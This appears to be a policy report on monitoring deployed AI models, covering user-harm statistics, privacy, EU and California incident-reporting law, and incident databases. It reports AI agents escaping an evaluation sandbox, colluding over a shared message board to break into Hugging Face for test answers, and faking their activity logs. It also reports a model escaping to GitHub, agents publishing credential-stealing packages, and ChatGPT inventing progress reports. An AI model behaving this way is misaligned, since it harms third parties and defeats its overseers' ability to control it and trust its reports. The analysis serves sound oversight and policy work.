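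Some actions happen entirely out of the developer's view. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT to write an Excel macro (a small program that automates work in a spreadsheet) to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the macro deleted whole rows. The user ran it and lost all their data. OpenAI could detect the failure only because the user came back and complained in the same conversation. Otherwise the record would have contained only the request and a macro that did roughly what the user asked.

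Agents may also become harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK institute AISI found newer models harder to oversee.

### User reports

Users often notice failures before the developer does. In March 2025, OpenAI executives were receiving emails from users about strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT, according to the same New York Times investigation. Such reports are useful warnings, but they don't reliably show how common a problem is. One participant in NIST's workshops said that people ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users answer them.

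Sheahan's method looks for dissatisfaction that users never formally report. AI judges, models instructed to assess other models' work, search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood worsened. They then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, rate its severity from 0 to 7, and group similar problems together. Unlike an ordinary classifier, the judges do not need a list of failures to look for. They found, for instance, that ChatGPT had told a user it would keep working in the background, which it could not do, and then invented progress reports while the user waited for hours.

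Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's published principles for its models. This makes worsening mood a useful but modest signal. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, about 2% of those with worsening mood would, and AI judges would find nothing wrong in 98 out of 100. More capable judges were better at finding real problems without raising false alarms. OpenAI's o1, then about a year old, did worse than o3, which did worse than GPT-5, so this kind of monitoring could improve as models do.

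But the method depends on users becoming unhappy. In one case, ChatGPT helped a user who was trying to make a girl cry. The judges noticed only because the user became anxious, although the person most at risk was the girl, who was not in the conversation. Flattery is even harder to detect because it may please users, so a search for worsening moods could have missed much of the sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update. Sheahan reports that judges sometimes found problems that users seemed not to notice, but these too were in conversations where the user's mood had worsened.

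### Effects on people

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* pointed out that even tiny percentages meant many people, because the company had more than 800 million weekly users.

| Signs in conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, out of 800 million |
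|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI produced these figures by writing detailed guides to the signs it was looking for and to good and bad answers, checking its definitions with outside experts, and measuring how often the signs appeared in real conversations. Some people showed more than one kind of sign, so the rows overlap. OpenAI called the figures initial and warned that they could change materially as its methods improved.

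The base-rate problem explains why. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags only one harmless message in 100,000, and a typical user sends 100 messages a week. The chance that it wrongly flags at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100 ≈ 0.1%

That is already more than the 0.07% of users whom OpenAI counted as possibly having psychosis or mania. To measure a rate this low, a system would have to make far fewer mistakes, or OpenAI would have to correct for them. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases, but it published no error rates with its estimates, so they are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

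OpenAI also estimated that its update cut unsatisfactory answers by 65% in real conversations about psychosis, mania, suicide and self-harm. A change over time can be more reliable than a single figure, because many measurement errors affect both periods equally. But OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to measure it, so the model may have learned to satisfy the guides more than to help people. In a more independent check, clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers.

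The 2026 updates mostly measured how models answer. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a public test set developed with more than 80 licensed experts, covering everyday stress and relationships as well as emergencies. By then, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. If 2025 rates still held, about 700,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 1.5 million would show signs of suicidal planning.

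The risk that a person will harm themselves or someone else may become clear only over several conversations, so a system that examines each one separately can miss it. OpenAI now carries short safety summaries from one conversation to the next. In its tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

None of these figures show whether ChatGPT made anyone better or worse. Troubled people may seek out a chatbot, so many of its users could be troubled even if it had no effect on them. To find out whether it had an effect, researchers have to follow people over time or compare users with similar people who use the chatbot less. Effects on people matter most, but they are the slowest to measure and the easiest to dispute. In March 2025, OpenAI and an MIT laboratory published troubling findings about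 heavy users, and OpenAI's safety researchers suggested nudging people to take breaks during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and OpenAI took up the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they would tell few other people. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones. The contractors did not see usernames, and OpenAI tried to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details could get through. These contractors were rating answers to improve the model, but safety reviewers may have to read equally intimate material. Users probably don't expect either group to read their conversations. A 2025 ruling by the EU's top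 court, cited in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), makes the company that collects the data responsible for telling them.

Developers reply that they can learn a lot without anyone reading conversations. Staff who use Clio see only summaries of groups of conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final summaries when they audited a run on 5,000 conversations. But such an audit covers only the leaks that auditors test for, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker could extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

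*Urania* (2025) describes a successor that uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about a single conversation from the published results. In its simplest form, differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one conversation changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. The analyst chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. For example, to publish the number of conversations in a group, the analyst can add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the count will typically be off by about 10, which hardly affects a group of 5,000 but hides whether a group of three exists.

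Google has since used Urania on requests to its image tool Nano Banana, without anyone viewing individual images or conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) calls the privacy guarantees "mathematical, not heuristic", but they protect single conversations rather than people. With an ε of 0.1, the factor for one conversation is about 1.1. For someone with 100 conversations, it could be as high as e^10, or about 22,000, which is practically no guarantee. *Urania* lists protection for whole users as an open problem.

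Differential privacy also can't detect individual emergencies. It prevents any single conversation from noticeably affecting the results, so the results can't reveal that one person is planning a murder. For that, a developer needs classifiers and, at some point, probably a human reader. In the earlier example with the better second check, people would read 1,855 of 100 million conversations, or about one in 54,000. More than half of the conversations they read would be harmless. This intrudes much less than reading conversations at random, and it is easier to defend if the company tells users about it and limits what reviewers may do with what they read.

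### Who cannot see what

Some customers protect their privacy with a zero-retention agreement, under which the developer does not keep their inputs and outputs. The developer can still check requests as they arrive, but if it learns of a new kind of failure a month later, it cannot search these customers' past conversations for it. The results in *Clio* exclude these customers and all other business use, including every company that uses Claude through its programming interface. Sheahan's method covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Published evidence on how people use AI therefore covers individuals using chatbots much better than companies running agents.

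Business customers may have their own logs, but these are also incomplete. Employees sometimes use personal accounts, which their employer can't monitor, to ask chatbots work questions. Each customer also sees only its own use, so a failure that affects one request in a million could occur at hundreds of companies without any of them noticing a pattern.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot even count the people who run it on their own machines. A participant in NIST's workshops called these models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A company that hosts an open-weight model for others could monitor it, but anyone who wanted to avoid monitoring could run the model elsewhere.

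Outside researchers mostly test models through programming interfaces, where models can behave differently than in the apps most people use. Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had more access than most in August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information on how real users talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, and together with Google DeepMind they gave it special access to study the differences between interfaces and apps. Transluce then simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models from several companies. Newer models handled obvious crises much better than older ones but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut situations, such as stories and role-play about suicide. The companies' information made the tests more realistic, but because the users were simulated, the researchers could measure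 how models respond to a crisis but not how often one occurs.

Regulators usually cannot see directly how people use AI models. The European Commission can now evaluate models itself, but testing a model would not show it people's conversations with that model. The Commission depends largely on reports from developers, their customers, researchers and users to learn about failures in use.

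## What developers must report, and how the rules handled the Hugging Face incident

A regulator that cannot watch people use a model has to rely on what developers tell it. Developers already have to report some incidents to the EU and to California, and New York and Illinois will add their own reporting requirements on 1 January 2027. The first major test of these rules was in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and data. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, but EU law probably did, though partly because of which models happened to be involved.

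### The reporting duties

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | To whom | How fast | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Serious incidents" | The Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Nothing automatically |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 | Companies that have signed the Code | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | The AI Office | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Nothing automatically |
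| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | The market regulator of the country where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Nothing automatically |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents" | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A yearly summary that combines all reports |
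| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, much as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | A yearly report from that office |

Illinois's act requires incident reports too, as the American Enterprise Institute notes in its comparison of the three state laws.

The EU has two sets of rules because its AI Act separates models from systems. A system is a product built around a model for some use. GPT-5.6 is a model, while a recruitment tool that uses it to rank job applicants is a high-risk system.

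Article 55 applies to models that the EU identifies partly by its compute threshold. It doesn't set a reporting deadline in days, so the deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. A company that signs must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved an incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform for as long as they are in use. Article 73 requires providers to report and investigate serious incidents, and to tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could hide the cause. These articles are the EU's closest equivalent to the drug-style monitoring that Stein and Dunlop recommend, but they will have little effect for some time because in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk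 systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys.

California asks for much less than the EU. A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text of the law at Counsel Stack. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. The state shares them with the governor and the legislature but may remove what a company calls a trade secret, CalMatters (2025) reported.

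The deadlines differ enough to matter in an emergency. If a developer learned on 1 March of a security breach that all these laws cover, it would have to tell New York by 4 March and, if it had signed the Code, the AI Office by 6 March. It would have to tell California by 16 March, or within a day if someone's life were in danger.

But a short deadline is useful only if the law counts the event as an incident. If someone killed themselves after months of conversations with a chatbot, the model's provider might have to report it in the EU, where serious incidents include those that "indirectly" lead to a death, though it would be difficult to establish that the chatbot contributed. In California the same death would not qualify, because the law counts a single death only if it results from a loss of control over a model or from someone stealing, altering or gaining access to its parameters.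 California's reporting rules therefore don't cover most of the harm that OpenAI has tried to measure among ChatGPT's users, even when it is fatal.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking, so it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. It confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet, and told them to hack only inside it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models got out, reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems.

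Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI took several more days to connect the attack to its own test. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July and named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

OpenAI then let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had tried to isolate from one another, had discovered a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

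Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told California legislators on 10 August that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to search 141,000 of its test logs. The search found three cases in which Anthropic's models had entered real organisations' systems, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, and Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

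Anthropic found three cases in 141,000 logs, about one in 47,000, and apparently missed them until it had a reason to look. Reporting deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that never searches its logs may have nothing to report. Anthropic's search also shows that one company's report can be useful to another, but California's law gives the state no authority to pass a report on to other developers with the same weakness.

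### Why California's law did not cover it

At the same hearing Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 applies only if the model took more than 10^26 operations to train and the incident fits one of four definitions, so "threshold" could refer to either requirement. *Recommended Amendments to California’s AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, criticises both requirements. The table compares the four definitions with what happened at Hugging Face.

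| Type of critical safety incident | Extra condition | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's parameters without permission | It results in death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | It causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no known injury |
| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No known harm on anything like that scale |
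| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Some agents faked their logs; whether the conditions were met is arguable |

The first three definitions clearly exclude the incident, whatever the models' training compute. It is less clear whether the fourth does. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion might not apply if some agents faked their logs without the test calling for it.

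OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI argues that no developer can make that judgement with confidence. Several hundred agents cooperating in an attack on another company seems like good evidence of increased risk, but a company that would rather not report could easily argue that nothing the agents did came close to killing fifty people.

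The compute threshold is a separate obstacle, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it mattered. LawAI notes that public information does not settle whether the internal model mainly responsible for the break-in was above or below 10^26 operations. To separate the two causes, it helps to change one rule at a time:

- If California had lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations and left the definitions alone, the first three would still have excluded the incident. The fourth would have been as doubtful as before.
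- If it had kept the threshold but made every cyberattack that a model carries out on its own reportable, OpenAI would have had to report this one if either model was above 10^26. If both were below, it would not.

The definitions were therefore enough to keep the incident out of the state's records. The threshold may also have excluded it, but confirming that would require a compute figure that OpenAI has not published.

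The state also pointed to the type of event. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. The version of SB 1047 that Governor Newsom vetoed also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, so if Wiener is right, different wording could have covered the incident without a lower threshold. When he said this, Wiener was running for Congress partly on his AI safety record, so he had an interest in the comparison.

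Newsom ordered a review in an executive order on 18 September (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). According to LawAI, the order called for a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover a loss of control like the one in the Hugging Face incident. The review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. It proposes expanding incident reporting and requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

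LawAI proposes a remedy for each obstacle. It would replace the injury requirements with a list of observable events that developers must report whether or not anyone was harmed, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, a model attacking a computer system on its own, or the theft of an unreleased model's parameters. It would also attach the duty to the developer rather than the model, so that a company that counts as a frontier developer would have to report incidents with any of its general-purpose models, including those still in training. The company could then decide whether to report an incident without working out how many operations it took to train the model involved.

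Under this second change, the compute threshold would still determine which companies must report, but not which incidents. A developer that had never trained a model above 10^26 would still have no duty to report, however capable its models were.

LawAI also wants reports of near misses. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, well before the break-in. If that had counted as a near miss subject to California's 15-day deadline, the state would have had a report by 15 June, 11 days before the start of the period that METR investigated. A few lines about odd behaviour in a test might not have led anyone to act, particularly as SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

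If companies had to report every near miss, state officials could also spend their time on thousands of harmless cases. AI agents often attempt things in tests that they shouldn't, since provoking such attempts is one purpose of testing. LawAI tries to limit the reports by asking for near misses and other events that the developer considers important for public safety, health or national security. The company would have some discretion over these less serious events, but it would always have to report the listed ones.

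### Why it was probably reportable in the EU

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the break-in. In their *Lawfare* article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) examine whether the law required it to.

The Act's drafters wrote its definition of a serious incident for AI systems and never adapted it when they added rules for models. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, the company isn't critical infrastructure in the EU's legal sense, and nothing public points to a serious enough infringement of rights. The remaining possibility is harm to property, but in this part of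 the Act property seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI had no duty to report.

The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that also count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. The Code of Practice has similar wording. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission is the only body that enforces these rules, and it has said it will follow its guidelines. OpenAI has also signed the Code.

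It is still not obvious that a breach "related to the model" includes an attack by the model on somebody else. Bastians and Herbosch point out that the Commission's examples include "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters to somewhere outside its developer's control, so a model can be the attacker. This example supports the broader reading but does not settle the question, because the victim of self-exfiltration is the developer, whereas here it was another company. The Code supports the broader reading more firmly, because it requires a report if a model's involvement directly or indirectly led to a serious cybersecurity breach, without specifying whose systems must be breached. It also lists cyberattacks among the systemic risks that companies must address.

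It is also unclear whether the Act covered the models. Broadly, it applies to models that a company has put on the EU market. OpenAI said that the internal model behind most of the attack was "not intended for public release", so that model alone might not have created a duty to report. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol brought the whole incident within the Act, because a model's involvement can be indirect. If so, OpenAI also had to report on the internal model, since a report that left out the model behind most of the attack would probably lack the "relevant information" that the Act demands.

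The duty to report thus depended on which agents OpenAI happened to put in the test and when it released one of them. If it had run the same test with the internal model alone, the damage to Hugging Face could have been identical, but the legal case for reporting would have been much weaker. The case would have been better than that if OpenAI had still used Sol but released it a month later. Some legal scholars hold that the Act already binds a company while it is building a model that it plans to sell in the EU, even though the Commission cannot enforce the rules until release. But that argument does not cover a model that a company never means to sell.

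Under the EU rules, the results and the incident were still relevant even though they came from an evaluation with the safeguards switched off. The Act requires developers of these models to carry out adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and the Code expects developers to report what a model can do when testers have drawn out its full abilities. Switching off the safeguards was part of that kind of test.

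Two other cases suggest that OpenAI does not always read its duties so broadly. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of Ruby software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Bastians and Herbosch think legal uncertainty may partly explain this.

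Another possible explanation is that Hugging Face had already announced the attack before OpenAI disclosed its part. A company has less to lose by reporting something its victim has made public. But three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the day before its Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI had volunteered that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

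Bastians and Herbosch want the AI Office to state that attacks by a model count as reportable incidents, and to clarify when near misses do. They would also extend reporting to unreleased models whose actions have a substantial and foreseeable effect in the EU, though they are not sure the current Act allows it. They suggest rewarding companies that report. Under the Code, a report is already not an admission of wrongdoing. The EU could also protect companies from penalties for what they disclose, as aviation regulators do for some safety reports, but full protection would be hard to defend if a company had ignored obvious warnings. The AI Office could instead promise to treat prompt reports as a sign of good faith, which would preserve more of its power to penalize companies and would not require new legislation.

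### Models that nobody has released

The incident is a problem for proposals to start oversight at release, because customers were not yet using the agents when they attacked Hugging Face. No user complained, no classifier was checking ordinary conversations for signs of trouble, and the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models were switched off. Guru told the legislators that the safeguards on Anthropic's released models would have blocked Anthropic's own three incidents, so in these cases, at least, the models were more dangerous before release than after.

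Supporters of monitoring can reply that it does not have to start at release. Stein and Dunlop had already extended the idea to a developer's internal use. Someone watching the agents' actions during the test could have caught them leaving the sandbox, and the work is the same as watching agents that work for customers. The laws, however, tie monitoring to release. Article 72 of the EU Act, for example, concerns systems that are already on the market.

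One argument for compute thresholds is that they can apply to a model before its release. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be well before release. California's definition of a frontier model covers models used only inside the company, and incident reports under SB 53 must include whether the incident involved internal use. But regulators can know that a model exists without knowing what it has done. If OpenAI's internal model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, California had jurisdiction over it, but OpenAI still had no clear duty to tell the state that the model had attacked another company.

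SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. These summaries could warn officials about a model before an incident. LawAI objects that the duty covers only the assessments a company chooses to conduct, so a company that examines its models less closely has less to report. LawAI instead wants regular reports on every category of catastrophic risk, with an update within 24 hours if a risk rises well above the level last reported.

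OpenAI itself has accepted that SB 53 starts too late. It opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but on 22 August it said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It asked for stronger cybersecurity rules and for monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation as well as after deployment (Goryachev, 2026, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*). OpenAI has also called for common international standards on incident reporting. These would suit a company that otherwise has to follow four sets of definitions and deadlines, but would also make it easier for one government to use another's reports. The EU Act already lets European regulators share confidential information with their American counterparts.

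### Checking what developers report

Even with a perfect definition, a regulator would still depend on a company's description of its own failure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. The state has few ways to tell whether an absence of reports means that nothing reportable has happened, that companies have not looked for incidents, or that they have found incidents and not reported them.

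The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) to advise California and other governments on this problem. It supports the bargain in SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, and disclose the evidence for them. In return, the government must be able to check companies' claims about risks and whether their practices work. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think early choices will matter for years, including which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks must be, and how officials sort urgent incident reports from trivial ones. They want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and to increase the supply of people and organisations able to evaluate models.

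The bargain is attractive when technology changes faster than legislation. Lawmakers who impose detailed rules too early may entrench bad ones, and those who wait may leave people exposed, so it makes sense to collect evidence first. But in the Hugging Face case, the state did not get that evidence through SB 53. It learned what had happened from OpenAI's public statements and from investigators OpenAI had chosen to admit. A government that trusts developers without requiring them to disclose information has nothing to verify.

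METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Nobody could read the logs of 1,200 agents unaided in a few weeks, so the investigators used an OpenAI model from the same family as one of the attackers. A government that wanted independent verification would have to pay for the work itself and, preferably, use another company's model.

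OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It gave METR and Redwood access to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it contains little about what OpenAI knew and when, which a regulator would most need to know to decide whether the company had been careless.

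LawAI proposes letting Cal OES compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved with outside experts, and publish its findings. Developers would have to keep the evidence for five years. California could also confidentially warn other developers about a weakness they might share. The state already has general powers to investigate companies, but powers written for AI incidents would let it investigate without waiting to be invited.

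SB 813, which California passed in August, requires the state by 1 January 2028 to certify independent organisations that can test frontier models. But as Moses points out, it doesn't require developers to hire one. Certification might help a government decide whose findings to trust, but the companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to volunteer for testing.

Public documents are easier to check. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its latest releases. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control", and the group said it had not done so. Whether or not the accusation is right, an outside group could make it because the commitment was public and anyone could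 look for the assessments. Nobody outside government can check a confidential incident report in the same way, or notice that a company never filed one.

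## What incident records can and cannot show

Most official incident reports are confidential, so researchers studying whether AI is becoming safer or more dangerous rely on public collections, which draw mainly on the news. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that the number of incidents in one collection rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. The rise could mean that AI systems fail more often, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested in their failures.

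### How an event enters the record

A US non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, whose incident numbering had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. Volunteers send in reports, mostly news articles, and editors decide which ones describe an event where an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the database's 5,866 submissions.

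The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, compiles incident records automatically. It uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events, about 1,000 a day, into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI could plausibly lead to harm) and everything else, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. By early December 2026, the OECD listed about 19,700 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database.

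The two totals are hard to compare. In November, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* classed a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs to AI as a hazard, along with a story about Microsoft lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. The OECD also adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later article is likely to create a new entry. Lawsuits and follow-up stories often appear months afterwards, so one death can produce several entries.

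Editors' choices affect the smaller collection just as much. It added 148 entries from May to July 2026, and 15 of them concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes searching back through local news after seeing reports of manipulated videos around the country's election. The search preserved a record of events that the international press had missed, but the 15 entries don't show that Kosovo has an unusual number of AI incidents. Some of the 148 entries also concern incidents from years earlier, including a wrongful arrest in 2021.

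Before a harmful event appears in either collection, someone has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, and keep a record. The record has to reach someone who will report it, the collection has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the collection's definition. If half of the remaining events got through each of these six steps, only one in 64 would appear.

Some kinds of harm are much more likely to be reported than others. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user can make world news, while a credit-scoring model that marks down people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never be reported. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, notes that news coverage over-represents large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331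 incidents involving children, warns that emotional dependence and other slow harms rarely produce an event that anyone can report. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) points out that people also seldom report safeguards that worked. The registry collects failures of AI agents, and its largest block of cases comes from a single research site, so it does not estimate how often agents fail.

### Reports, use and harm per use

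Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count mixes up three things:

recorded incidents = share of incidents recorded × amount of use × incidents per use

"Exposure" means the amount of use, and so the opportunities for harm. Suppose a collection gains 100 reports about chatbots one year and 200 the next, while conversations grow from 10 million to 30 million. Reports have doubled, but reports per million conversations have fallen by a third, from 10 to about 6.7. If the collection recorded 10% of incidents in both years, the risk per conversation also fell by a third.

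But reporting habits may have changed. If 10% of incidents were recorded in the first year, 1,000 actually occurred, or 100 per million conversations. The table shows how the second year's result depends on the share recorded that year.

| Share recorded in the second year | Actual incidents | Incidents per million conversations | Change in risk per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 33 | Down by two thirds |
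| 10% | 2,000 | 67 | Down by a third |
| 6.7% | 3,000 | 100 | None |
| 5% | 4,000 | 133 | Up by a third |

The apparent improvement disappears if the share of incidents that is recorded falls by a third, and it reverses if the share falls further. Such a fall is plausible, because a chatbot failure that made headlines in 2023 may now be too ordinary to cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, suggests that growing under-reporting of this kind probably far outweighs the extra reports that come with greater public attention. A new legal duty to report would raise the recorded share, and could make the count jump even if nothing had got worse.

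*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to correct for such changes by adjusting for the delay between an event and its report, and by using Google search trends to separate bursts of attention from changes in risk. The search data provide only a rough correction, because they measure public interest in AI rather than editors' willingness to cover another failure.

The kind of use matters too. If all 20 million extra conversations were about recipes, the number of risky conversations would not have grown, and twice as many incidents would mean that each risky conversation had become twice as likely to lead to one. The OECD notes on its website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this compares incidents with news coverage instead of use, so a large increase in articles about AI companies' profits would make AI look safer.

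### Trend categories and a case study

Mengesha and colleagues compare two periods to see whether exposure and harm per use rose or fell. The comparison doesn't require exact totals, because an error that stays the same in both periods cancels out. The analyst first defines who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. Direct records are the best evidence, followed by estimates from partial sources and then experts' judgement. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no answer.

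| Category | Exposure | Harm per use | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue current measures |
| Unclassifiable | One or both trends unclear | | Collect better data |

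A "mitigating" trend does not mean that fewer people are being harmed. In the example above, if reporting habits stayed the same, the trend would be mitigating even though twice as many incidents occurred.

In their main case study, the researchers looked at how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when Americans sought support for suicidal thoughts. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The OECD had eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one case from 2024 and three from 2025 remained.

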